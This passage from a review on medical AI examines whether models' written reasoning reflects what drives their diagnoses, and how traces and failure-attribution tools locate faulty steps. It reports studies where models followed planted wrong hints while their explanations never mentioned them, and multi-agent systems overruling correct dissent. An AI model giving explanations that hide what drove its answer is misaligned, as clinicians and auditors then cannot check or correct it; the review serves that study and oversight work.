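The researchers put the edited text back as though the model had just written it, and let it add only its final answer. When an edit should have changed the answer, LLaVA-Med gave the answer the edit implied in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma did so in 61.6%. When the researchers instead presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9%. A researcher who ran only the second test would have concluded that LLaVA-Med mostly ignores its reasoning.

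These results balance Xu and colleagues' by showing that a medical model's answer can follow its written reasoning even when the image contradicts it. They don't show that the model needed its original reasoning to reach its answer. A model might answer "yes" from the image alone, but "no" when made to continue from a paragraph that denies the mass. Both models relied more on the text when the researchers replaced the scan with a plain grey picture, and both were worst at following changes between left and right.

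How much the answer depends on the written reasoning also varies by model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of sentences were necessary for the answer in tests on film reviews and school mathematics. For the reasoning version of xAI's Grok-4, 48% were necessary on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. This was the model's highest share on any task. Medical questions often require combining several findings, so a model may rely more on its written reasoning to answer them. One model's result is thin evidence for this explanation, but it does show that written reasoning sometimes affects the answer to a medical question.

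### When reasoning makes the answer worse

Xu and colleagues' third argument is that asking for written reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Across nine models, accuracy changed by a median of −0.4 percentage points compared with asking for the answer alone. The three strongest models changed by no more than one point, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 12.1 points and a smaller Qwen model lost 10.7.

For the strongest models, this is consistent with the view that the written reasoning makes no difference. Llama's 12-point loss in accuracy suggests the opposite, because it means that the reasoning, or the instruction to write it, changed many answers for the worse.

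A larger study found losses of this kind on real clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models with and without written reasoning on 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks, such as extracting findings from notes, used health records, case reports and online consultations. Written reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%). GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while weaker models lost more. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points.

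Accuracy fell more when the reasoning was longer. Wu and colleagues compared each model's scores with and without reasoning on the same cases, so the tendency of hard cases to produce long reasoning can't fully explain the drop. Accuracy fell less when the reasoning stayed close to the medical terms in the note. The study measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the written reasoning was faithful, but it does give designers of a diagnostic chain a reason to test the extraction step with and without reasoning. If reasoning makes that step less accurate, linking each finding to its source line would give the clinician something to check without the same loss of accuracy.

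### Removing the findings a model cites

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders edit a model's hidden reasoning, so researchers often change the question and run the model again. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 100 MedQA questions. They report that removing a reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

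For each step, the model gave a reason and copied the words in the question that supported it. The researchers replaced those words in the question with "REDACTED", and the model then answered from scratch. This tested the written reasoning only indirectly, because it removed a finding from the case and left the model free to write new reasoning.

In their printed example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and a blood test shows white cells with large compartments full of microbes. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" but left in the next sentence, which said that the baby had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". Even without that sentence, the silver hair and the blood test would point to the same disease, so a good doctor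 would keep the diagnosis too. The 10% therefore measures how often a single quoted finding was indispensable, and exam questions usually contain several clues.

Removing steps lowered accuracy for all three models, although Afolabi and colleagues write that it improved answers more often than it harmed them. Their claim compares rates for groups of very different size. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. On average, removing steps made 5% of the correct answers wrong and 31% of the incorrect answers right. That is about 4.6 answers lost and 2.5 gained, which agrees with the reported fall in accuracy from 92% to 90%. The same calculation for Claude gives a fall of about eight points. This matches the paper's results table, but the main text reports a fall of one point.

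In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) used a similar method on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered and named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), a pattern the researchers call the "correctness paradox". They suggest that a model can reach a right answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible medical reasons.

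A simpler explanation for much of the paradox is that models often have low confidence in their wrong answers, and almost any edit may change a low-confidence answer. Bolla and colleagues' data support this. They also used GPT-4o-mini to reword each question without changing any clinical detail, and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

| Model | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
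|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had labeled important. For those models, the test can't separate the effect of the concept from general instability. The other three changed their answers more often after the removal than after rewording, so the cited concepts probably had some effect on their answers. The models' answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same question, and the answers that varied most were the most sensitive to removals, as expected if instability contributed to the changes.

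In the paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini named DiGeorge syndrome as one of its five concepts for a newborn with a heart defect, and the researchers counted it as causal. But the version of the question they print doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome, so it is unclear what they removed.

Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%, a result that doesn't depend on the removals. Some of this gap may come from different names for the same concept. Still, a hospital that gets the same diagnosis from two models shouldn't assume that they relied on the same findings.

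### Following a wrong hint

Experimenters can avoid the problem of redundant clues by adding a hint that points to one particular answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each of their 100 questions, always naming a wrong option. They then searched the models' explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint".

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned relying on the hint |
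|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

These are the clearest signs of unfaithful explanation in the medical studies. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points, so the hint decided many of the answers, yet the explanations from two of the models never mentioned it. Claude's explanations mentioned it about half the time, but Claude followed the hint just as often in those cases. Disclosure would have warned the reader, but it didn't make the answer any safer.

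The test's design limits what it shows about clinical use. The models had no reason to doubt the hint, and accepting an examiner's statement is not quite like deferring to a hunch in a referral letter. The researchers also asked for only two to four sentences of explanation and didn't see any longer working text in which a model might have mentioned the hint. Their search for set phrases could also miss a subtle acknowledgement, though spot checks found no errors.

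Afolabi and colleagues also tested a weaker influence by repeating Turpin and colleagues' experiment, in which the answer to every solved example was B. This had misled older models, but the three newer models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of cases. A hospital therefore can't assume that a failure found in one generation of models persists in the next.

Models that read images are open to similar influences. According to Bhowal and colleagues, Moll and colleagues gave such models chest X-rays with a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. The textual cues shifted the explanations more than the visual ones did. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports that several systems ignored the X-ray for every finding tested. If such a system writes "opacity in the left lower lobe", that statement can't be based on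 the X-ray.

### Do similar patients get similar reasoning?

An auditor who has checked the reasoning for one patient will want to know whether the result holds for the next patient with a similar problem. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for this consistency in 750 pieces of written reasoning. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced them by each diagnosing 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts.

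GPT-5.4 turned each text into a graph, a set of points joined by labelled arrows. In one graph, the model at first puts the probability of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, at 60%. Arrows then mark small nodules and swollen lymph nodes as evidence against that disease and for sarcoidosis, which ends as the most likely diagnosis at 65%. Patel, a physician, checked 30 graphs against the original texts and found over 98% of the arrows correct.

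He then measured how alike the graphs were on a scale from 0 to 1. Graphs for clinically similar cases scored 0.475 on average, and graphs for dissimilar cases scored 0.472. When GPT-5.4 processed the same text twice, the two graphs scored 0.825, so the measure can detect similarity. Accuracy also made little difference, with pairs of models scoring 0.488 when both were right and 0.484 when both were wrong.

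The measure is much better at comparing the form of the reasoning than its medical content. About 89% of a typical score came from features such as the mix of arrow types, which any two graphs are likely to share. When Patel compared only the findings, diagnoses and descriptive terms, similar cases overlapped slightly more than dissimilar ones, but both overlaps were close to zero. Two graphs of the same text scored only 0.43 on this comparison.

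The study also defined "similar" broadly. Patel grouped the cases by organ system and then by the similarity of their text, but the journal chooses unusual cases, so two lung cases may call for quite different reasoning. Without results from doctors on the same cases, nobody knows how much consistency to expect. The study gives auditors reason not to generalise from one well-reasoned case, but it doesn't show that the models lack stable methods. It also doesn't test faithfulness, since a model could reason differently about each patient and describe its reasoning correctly every time.

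### Decorative or unfaithful?

Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative when it doesn't cause the final answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did cause it. Suppose a model recognises gout immediately from a swollen big toe and high uric acid, and then writes that these two findings suggest gout. If deleting the text wouldn't change the answer, the text is decorative, but it still names the right causes. It would fail one of Barez and colleagues' four conditions for faithfulness, which requires each stated step to affect the answer, but it wouldn't mislead a doctor about where the diagnosis came from.

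Reasoning can also influence the answer and still mislead. For example, the sarcoidosis reasoning may have produced the diagnosis, but it leaves out the consultant's letter, so readers can't see the consultant's influence.

The two faults require different precautions. If the reasoning is decorative, a doctor who corrects a mistake in it and asks the model to continue may get the same diagnosis again, so the doctor has to correct the question or the findings instead. If the reasoning omits an influence, the doctor has to look for it elsewhere, for instance in the record of everything the model received. Xu and colleagues say they tested only for decorative reasoning, which they accept may still help a reader check an answer.

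Their evidence is also narrower than the title of their paper suggests. All the questions were multiple choice, so a model could pick an answer without working it out. When the researchers shuffled the options for GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy fell from 77% to 39%, so it may have depended heavily on the position of the answers. The 72.9% figure comes from 11 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. The researchers stored only the answers, not the reasoning, from the other three models, which are commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5). The study therefore does not show how often a current leading model's reasoning would reflect a changed finding in a patient's notes.

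### From single answers to diagnostic chains

In a diagnostic chain, later steps use some of the text that earlier steps write. In the back-pain case, the search program received only the list of findings, so it had to search for back pain without fever. A different list would have produced a different search. A designer can make an intermediate output causally necessary by passing only that output to the next step, much as a concept bottleneck passes on only its scores.

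The guarantee is weaker when the next step is a language model. The model may receive the original notes as well as the list, as DeepRare's host does, or it may ignore the list and choose the most common diagnosis for a 61-year-old with back pain. The reasoning a model writes within a step may also have no effect on that step's output, even when the next step needs that output. For example, the model that interprets the blood test might write three sentences about arthritis and inflammation before passing on the words "no sign of infection". The ranking step needs those words, but the three sentences may have had no part in producing them.

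MAI-DxO's panel of simulated doctors cut the cost of tests, so the panel as a whole must have changed which tests the system ordered. But this overall result doesn't show that any particular objection from Dr. Challenger changed anything. To find out, someone would have to delete or reverse the objection and rerun the rest of the case.

Researchers have published several experiments that come close to this:

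- Zhao and colleagues removed whole components of DeepRare, but measured only the average effect on accuracy.
- *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which several AI specialists discuss a case. It edits clinical findings and measures how much its confidence in each diagnosis changes. These edits change the case itself, not something that one step has passed to another.
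- *CDEG* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of a diagnostic system that gathers evidence over many steps. It picks out evidence that may explain the difference, changes what a separate verifier sees, and observes which diagnosis the verifier prefers. This tests the importance of the evidence, but the verifier may not react as the original system would.

Outside medicine, *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step in an AI agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and reruns every later step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) surveys several related methods that delete or replace a single event in a run.

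There appears to be no published study that changes one intermediate output in a medical diagnostic chain, reruns the later steps, and compares the effect with that of changing the written reasoning. Such a study wouldn't be hard to do. In the back-pain case, an auditor could run the later steps 20 times with "no fever" on the list and 20 times with "fever since Monday". In a third set of 20, the auditor would keep "no fever" but reverse the sentence that blames the raised blood marker on arthritis, and let the model continue from there. Suppose spinal infection ranked first in two, 15 and two runs respectively. Changing the list would then have made a large difference to the diagnosis, while changing the sentence about arthritis would appear to have made none, so a clinician with only a minute to spare should see the list.

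## Can a trace show where a diagnosis went wrong?

To rerun the back-pain case with a corrected list of findings, an auditor needs everything the later steps received the first time. A log with only the final diagnosis, the rationale and the time of the request would not be enough. It also would not help anyone find the step where "fever since Monday" became "no fever", because it would omit the triage note and the list of findings.

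### What a trace has to contain

A usable trace starts with the source data as it stood when the chain ran. Clinical notes change, so the trace needs either a copy of the note or a reference to a fixed version of it. Otherwise, if a nurse corrects the temperature an hour later, an investigator who opens the current note will compare the list of findings with text the model never received.

The trace needs to record the full input and output of every call to a model. The input includes the standing instructions, the patient's data and whatever earlier steps passed on. Recording only the name of a prompt template isn't enough, because someone may later reword the template. The trace also needs the model's settings, such as how much randomness it used, and its exact version, because a supplier can update a model without renaming it.

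For a search step, the trace should include the query and the text of the documents retrieved, since guidelines and web pages change. For other tools, it should include the results and any failures. If a request for earlier blood cultures timed out and the chain continued, a trace that omitted the failure could make it look as if the system had decided not to check. Timestamps show the order of events, such as whether the C-reactive protein result arrived before or after the ranking.

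The trace should also cover what the clinician saw and did, which the AI software may not record. The list of findings might have been on the screen, behind a button or nowhere in the interface. Without knowing which, an investigator can't tell whether the clinician overlooked "no fever" or never had a chance to see it.

A trace this complete copies part of the patient's record into another system. Whether or not it has a legal duty to keep logs, the hospital has to control access to that copy and decide how long to keep it.

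### Spans, provenance and health records

Software engineers already have a common format for much of this in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. It divides a run into spans, each of which records one operation, its start and end times, and any details the developer attaches. Each span also includes the identifier of the span that started it, so the spans form a tree. The whole back-pain run would be the outermost span, with the five steps nested inside it. Within the search step, one span might cover the model call that wrote the query and another the search itself.

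Engineers rarely read such logs from top to bottom. Platforms such as Arize Phoenix let them filter the spans and open a branch only when they need its details (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*).

OpenTelemetry's conventions for language models have fields for the model's name and the amount of text it processed. By default, they leave out prompts and outputs because these may contain private data, though developers can choose to capture them. A hospital using the defaults might have a log that records that the extraction step took four seconds but omits the words "no fever".

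Nesting also shows which operation started which, but not which data each one used. The ranking step depends on the extraction step's output but isn't nested inside it. PROV, a provenance model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can describe that dependence. It has three basic elements: entities, such as documents and data; activities, which use and produce entities; and agents, the people, organisations or programs responsible. In the back-pain case, the extraction activity *used* the triage note, and the list of findings *was generated by* the extraction. The search activity then *used* the list.

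An auditor can follow these links back from the diagnosis to every document used to produce it. If the triage note turns out to belong to another patient, the hospital can also follow the links forward to find every output that relied on it.

Hospitals exchange records in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). Its Provenance entries, modelled on PROV, record who or what produced an item, such as a diagnosis, when, and from which sources. Its AuditEvent entries record actions in a system, such as opening a file. For the man with back pain, Provenance could link the proposed diagnosis to the software and the version of the note, while AuditEvent could show that a doctor opened the result at 14:06, but not that the doctor read the findings.

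Long prompts and model outputs don't fit naturally in either entry. A hospital would more likely keep them in the engineering log and store the run's identifier in the health record, so that an investigator can match the two.

All three formats record how information moved, but not whether it was correct. In the back-pain case, every provenance link could be correct even if the list contained a false finding.

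### The fever case as a trace

A shortened trace of the constructed case might look like this. The times and version numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Time | Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Extract findings (model 3.1, prompt 12) | Triage note, version 2: "back pain 10 days, worse at night… fever since Monday… took paracetamol"; temperature 37.1 °C; known rheumatoid arthritis | Back pain for ten days, worse at night; rheumatoid arthritis; no fever |
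| 14:02:11 | Retrieve evidence | Query: back pain without fever, older adult | Guideline passages on slipped discs and vertebral fractures |
| 14:02:19 | List hypotheses | Findings and passages | Vertebral fracture, slipped disc, muscle strain |
| 14:02:24 | Interpret tests | Findings; C-reactive protein high | Raised marker due to arthritis |
| 14:02:31 | Rank diagnoses | Findings, hypotheses, test reading | Vertebral fracture first, with rationale |
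| 14:06:40 | Clinician | Diagnosis and rationale on screen; list of findings closed | Accepts diagnosis after 40 seconds |

Comparing the first row's input with its output exposes the error. The note contains "fever since Monday", but the list contains "no fever". The rationale is consistent with every output in the table, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the error.

Even the right comparison takes some clinical judgement. The input also includes the temperature of 37.1 °C, so a hurried reviewer, or a program that checks for contradictions, might accept "no fever" as a fair reading. The reviewer has to notice the paracetamol and know that it lowers a temperature.

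The last row shows that the doctor accepted the diagnosis while the list of findings was closed, which the hospital could not have learned by studying the model. Opening the list by default might prevent another such error.

### Replay from a chosen step

The auditor can use replay to test whether the false finding changed the diagnosis. The software loads the stored outputs up to a chosen step, the auditor changes one of them, and the software reruns the remaining steps several times with the change and several times without it.

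The result of a rerun depends on which step it starts from. Suppose the auditor corrects the list to "fever since Monday" but reruns only the ranking step. That step still receives the old hypotheses, which don't include an infection, so it may well choose a fracture again, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the fever made no difference. If the rerun starts from the search step, the correction can bring in new guideline passages and new hypotheses. Starting one step earlier, with the original note, instead tests how often the extraction makes this mistake.

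Replay becomes less certain when the changed run needs information that the original run didn't collect. With fever on the list, for example, the chain might order blood cultures that nobody took. The replay then has to stop or continue with an invented result, like those Microsoft's Gatekeeper supplied in the MAI-DxO tests. New searches raise a similar problem because the index may now contain guidelines published since the original run. Replay is therefore more reliable for short chains that work from a complete record than for systems that question patients and order tests.

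### An audit of 14,400 medical runs

The back-pain chain passes information from one step to the next. In many medical systems, several AI agents discuss a case instead, each usually a language model with an assigned role such as radiologist. Their trace contains opinions, reviews and votes, so an auditor can also look for disagreement. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined such traces on a large scale.

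They tested six published systems: ColaCare, MAC, HealthcareAgent, MDAgents, MedAgents and ReConcile. In most of them, agents give opinions, and a coordinating agent combines them or checks for consensus. In some, the agents then review the result and repeat the process until they agree or reach a limit. ReConcile has no coordinator and chooses the answer by a vote weighted by each agent's confidence.

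The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from each of six medical datasets, three of text and three of images. Each system answered every question with four different language models, for a total of 14,400 runs. Within a run, the same model played every role.

The researchers derived the failure types from the traces. They collected 3,600 separate logs and had GPT-5.2 describe the errors in 720 of them. Two clinical experts condensed these descriptions into ten types. Two experts then labelled 360 further logs, with good agreement (an average kappa of 0.76), and found no error that needed a new type.

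For the main audit, another model, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, read each run at fixed points and marked whether a given failure had occurred, without influencing the run. To check for false findings, it compared an agent's statements with the original case. Its instructions include the example of an agent that reports a fever when the text says "afebrile", the reverse of the constructed error.

| Stage | Failure | Share of runs |
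|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | States something the case contradicts or doesn't contain | 16.63% |
| | Ignores the image or avoids the question | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Team lacks the specialty the case needs | 22.71% |
| | "Specialist" offers only generic reasoning | 42.73% |
| | Agent repeats earlier views without adding evidence | 98.42% |
| | Incompatible claims remain unresolved | 9.33% |
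| Decision | Wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| | An agent's role or style of writing counts as proof | 28.76% |
| | Agents give the same answer for incompatible reasons | 5.48% |
| | Decision changes between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% |

Each percentage covers only the runs in which the researchers could check for that failure. The 22.71%, for instance, excludes systems that don't choose specialties for each case.

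Clinical experts checked 400 of the auditing model's decisions, 200 flags and 200 passes, without seeing what the model had decided. Three experts reviewed each decision, and the majority view counted. They rejected 48 of the flags, about a quarter, and found a failure in six of the steps that the model had passed, so the percentages in the table are approximate. The model was less reliable than average on false findings, the failure closest to "no fever", and the experts also found some of these hard to judge.

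The most striking figure, 98.42%, is little help in judging any one run. Repeating a correct opinion does no harm, and with the stronger models the systems answered more than 90% of the questions in one dataset correctly while repeating themselves nearly all the time. The figure matters because an interface might present three agreeing agents as three separate opinions, even if the later agents only reworded the first opinion and added no evidence.

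Zhu and colleagues also report that deference to roles becomes more common as the discussion continues, rising from 35.30% of the coordinator's 4,802 first-round summaries to 68.75% of its 96 third-round summaries. But only runs without early agreement reach a third round, so the increase may largely reflect the difficulty of the remaining cases.

Discussion did not reliably improve the answers. GPT-5.2 answered 77 of 100 questions about research papers correctly on its own, and between 67 and 72 when used in the six systems. On one set of radiology questions, Gemini-3-Flash improved from 69 correct answers on its own to between 72 and 79 in the systems. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

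### A correct answer on record, and a record without dissent

In one published trace, MedAgents was asked whether the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged on a scan. The radiology agent correctly answered that they were. It also noted that something might be pressing on the brain. The cardiology and internal medicine agents called the ventricles normal. The coordinating agent acknowledged that the agents disagreed and that imaging expertise was relevant, but chose "normal" because two of the three agents had.

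This trace contains the right answer and a plain statement of why the system rejected it, neither of which appears in the final answer. Simply showing a doctor the two-to-one vote, with the radiologist dissenting, would have given them good reason to look at the scan.

The coordinator should not always follow the radiologist, because all three agents were the same language model, GLM-4.6V, and the one labeled "radiology" had no extra training. In another published case, about a CT scan of the pelvis, the auditing model flagged the coordinator for siding with the radiology agent against two others without checking the image. A doctor can use a dissent to decide where to look, but has to check the scan to determine which agent is right.

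The contrasting case used the same system and model. The question was whether an image from a patient with cirrhosis and an enlarged spleen showed hepatitis B or liver cancer. All three agents chose the same wrong answer for the same reason, a textbook link between cirrhosis, hepatitis B and liver cancer. The auditing model correctly recorded no suppressed minority, because no agent had disagreed. A hospital that reviewed only the runs with disagreement would have skipped this case.

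Clinicians can still find some unanimous errors by checking the agents' claims against the case. One question described a baby who was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting baby food. The paediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents all diagnosed galactosemia, an inability to process a sugar in milk, and claimed that baby food had introduced lactose. But the baby had tolerated feeding until then, so the timing fits hereditary fructose intolerance, the correct answer, much better.

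The 5.11% figure for overruled minorities is a share of all the runs checked, including those where the agents agreed from the start or the majority was right. The share of correct dissents that the systems overruled could be much higher, but the study doesn't report it. The figure also excludes ReConcile, because its vote produces no written justification to examine.

All the questions had fixed answers, and none of the runs involved a patient whose condition changed. Zhu and colleagues warn that systems that retrieve evidence, use other software or order tests may fail in further ways. DeepRare and MAI-DxO are both systems of this kind.

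### Can software find the faulty step?

Thousands of traces are too many to read by hand, so researchers are trying to automate failure attribution. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes failure attribution as a distinct and rapidly growing field that earlier surveys had not covered systematically.

The standard test is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains failed runs of multi-agent systems, and for each run a program has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the rest of the run adjust, would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest is the decisive one. In the back-pain case, the extraction would be the decisive step if correcting it led to the right diagnosis.

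The headline results in 2025 were 53.5% for naming the agent and only 14.2% for naming the step. Scores have since risen considerably. Who&When has two parts, one of 126 runs in which an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and one of 58 runs from a system that people designed. These are among the best results from 2026, all without access to the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, 126 runs | Step, 126 runs | Agent, 58 runs | Step, 58 runs |
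|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 reading the raw log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE* | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

The difference between 29.3% and 31.0% on the 58 runs is a single run, so the ranking of the top methods means little. But even the best methods point to the wrong step in nearly half of the failures in the first part and more than two thirds in the second.

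Naming the agent at fault is usually easier than naming the step, because one agent may act at several steps. It is no easier in a chain like the one in the back-pain case, where each component acts only once and naming it also identifies the step.

### Following an error back through the run

Bakish and colleagues found that a log's layout greatly affects how well a model can find the right step in it. When they grouped each agent's consecutive messages, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4 named the right step in 48.4% of runs, up from 20.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 45.2%, up from 19.8%. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, gained only 2.4 percentage points, perhaps because it could already work out the structure without the grouping.

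Their full method builds a dependency graph, a map of which steps relied on which earlier ones. One AI agent reads the failed run, divides it into actions, and summarises what each action received and produced. It draws an arrow wherever a later action inherited something connected with the failure. Each arrow has a note describing the error that the later action supposedly inherited. A second agent starts from a suspect action and works backwards. It moves the blame back along an arrow only if the original log confirms that the later action's output contains the error in the note.

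In the back-pain case, this agent might start at the ranking and follow "no fever" back through the search to the list of findings. It would stop at the extraction, because the error did not come from any earlier step. But without the triage note in the log, it couldn't tell whether the extraction had made the mistake or copied it from the note. Logs in Who&When show only part of each run, while some newer collections add the inputs and tool records that each step received. A hospital that stores full inputs could therefore give these methods more complete records than Who&When, their best-known test, does.

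Opus 5 named the right step in 55.2% of runs when it explored the graph in this way, and in 50.4% when it received the whole graph as one block of text. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers fell within three steps of the right one. That is a loose standard, because these runs have only about nine steps each, and a window of three steps on either side can cover seven of them.

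### Checking each handoff

A dependency graph can show that one step used another's output without showing whether it used that output correctly. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error goes into the final answer even though the graph's arrow from the program to the agent is correct.

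Their method therefore audits handoffs, the points at which one step takes up information from another. For each step, it estimates which earlier steps were relied on and selects at most two. A model called Jev then chooses among nine descriptions of how the later step used each selected source. These cover using the source faithfully, not using it, introducing an error (for instance by misreading the source), and passing on or repairing an existing error. Finally, Jev reads the whole run and these findings and names the decisive step, which may be one that no audit flagged.

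In the back-pain case, the handoff from the triage note to the list of findings should count as a misreading, and the handoff from the list to the search should count as passing on an error. The search step would therefore not count as the source of the error, although its query was also wrong for this patient.

The researchers tested the method's parts separately on four sets of runs. Adding only the dependencies changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 percentage points. Adding the audit findings raised it by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on every set. On three of the sets, the method matched or beat an audit of every possible handoff, while checking only 13% to 23% as many handoffs. Analysing all 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90, so a hospital could afford to try something similar.

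This research relies on replay less than the definition of a decisive error might suggest. Guo and colleagues describe AgenTracer, whose developers replayed runs with altered steps to produce training examples for a model. The trained model judges new runs by reading them. It named the right step in 37.3% of the 126 runs, well below the newer methods. For a single serious incident, a hospital could feasibly replay the case from each suspect step, using reading methods to choose which steps to try first.

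### Planted errors are easier to find

Some much higher scores come from runs in which researchers inserted the error themselves. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps of a failed run by their wording. It found the exact step with the error in 90.9% of 6,257 runs with planted errors. When they trained and tested it on 218 natural failures, it found the step in 27.1% of them.

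Length explains part of the gap. The runs with planted errors have about six candidate steps each, compared with 27 in the natural failures, so random guessing also does much better on them (31% against 9%). But planted errors may also leave marks that real ones don't. The program still found 86.8% of them after the researchers hid the content words, so it can hardly have relied on understanding what was wrong. Guo and colleagues found a more obvious mark in another set of planted errors. In 636 of 811 runs, the altered step was the only one that didn't match the system's own list of instructions. They removed the list before testing.

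Their handoff audits show the same difference. In one set of runs with planted errors, 59.5% of the decisions flagged as introducing an error were the decisive step. In the natural failures of Who&When, the figure was 11.9%, compared with 5.2% for unflagged decisions, so a flag in a natural run is at most weak evidence that the decision was the decisive step.

Duan and colleagues' program also did much worse on unfamiliar systems, which is a further problem for hospitals. On agent frameworks missing from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs, slightly less than the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

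### What carries over to medicine

Most of these attribution tests use non-medical tasks, such as the question about presidents' birthplaces, so their scores don't show how often the same software would find the faulty step in a diagnosis. A model that can spot a misread place name may miss an error that comes from overlooking that paracetamol can hide a fever. Zhu and colleagues' study is medical, but it measures how often ten types of failure occur, not whether software can identify the step that caused a wrong diagnosis.

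The tests also use only runs known to have failed, but a hospital may not know which of its runs failed. Many of the hospital's runs would contain no decisive error, and the published accuracies don't show how often software that checked every run would flag a harmless step as one.

Finally, Who&When traces each failure to a single error, the earliest decisive one. That suits an error like "no fever", which someone can correct in one place. It is less suited to DeepRare's most common mistake, giving the findings the wrong weight. The trace of such a run might contain an accurate list of findings, relevant papers and the right disease among the early candidates, yet still end with the wrong disease ranked first. A reviewer could compare every output with its source and find nothing to correct.

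## Do explanations help clinicians reach the right diagnosis and catch errors?

Unlike investigators, who can spend weeks on the trace of a wrong diagnosis, a doctor has to accept or reject a diagnosis before anyone knows whether it is right. To test whether explanations help with that decision, researchers have asked clinicians and members of the public to diagnose cases using AI advice, with and without reasons. Most of these experiments report how many final diagnoses were right, a figure that can improve even when participants have become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

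### How accuracy can rise while error-catching falls

Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and a clinician who doesn't follow it is right 60% of the time. Without an explanation, clinicians follow the AI in 60% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. An explanation raises these rates to 80% and 70%. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
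|---|---|---|
| Clinician right, AI right (800 patients) | 672 | 736 |
| Clinician right, AI wrong (200 patients) | 60 | 36 |
| Clinician right, all patients | 732 | 772 |
| Clinician accepts wrong advice | 100 | 140 |

Accuracy rises from 73.2% to 77.2%, but the share of wrong advice that the clinicians reject falls from 50% to 30%. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance.

In this example, the explanation makes clinicians 20 percentage points more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. They are no better at telling good advice from bad, and accuracy rises only because most of the advice is good. With the explanation, clinicians make eight more correct final diagnoses for every 100 patients the AI diagnoses correctly, and 12 fewer for every 100 it gets wrong. If the AI were right in fewer than 60% of cases, the same explanation would lower overall accuracy.

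Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake, under-reliance, by rejecting correct advice. A doctor who ignored the AI would never accept a wrong suggestion, but would gain nothing from the right ones. An informative trial therefore reports separately how often participants followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

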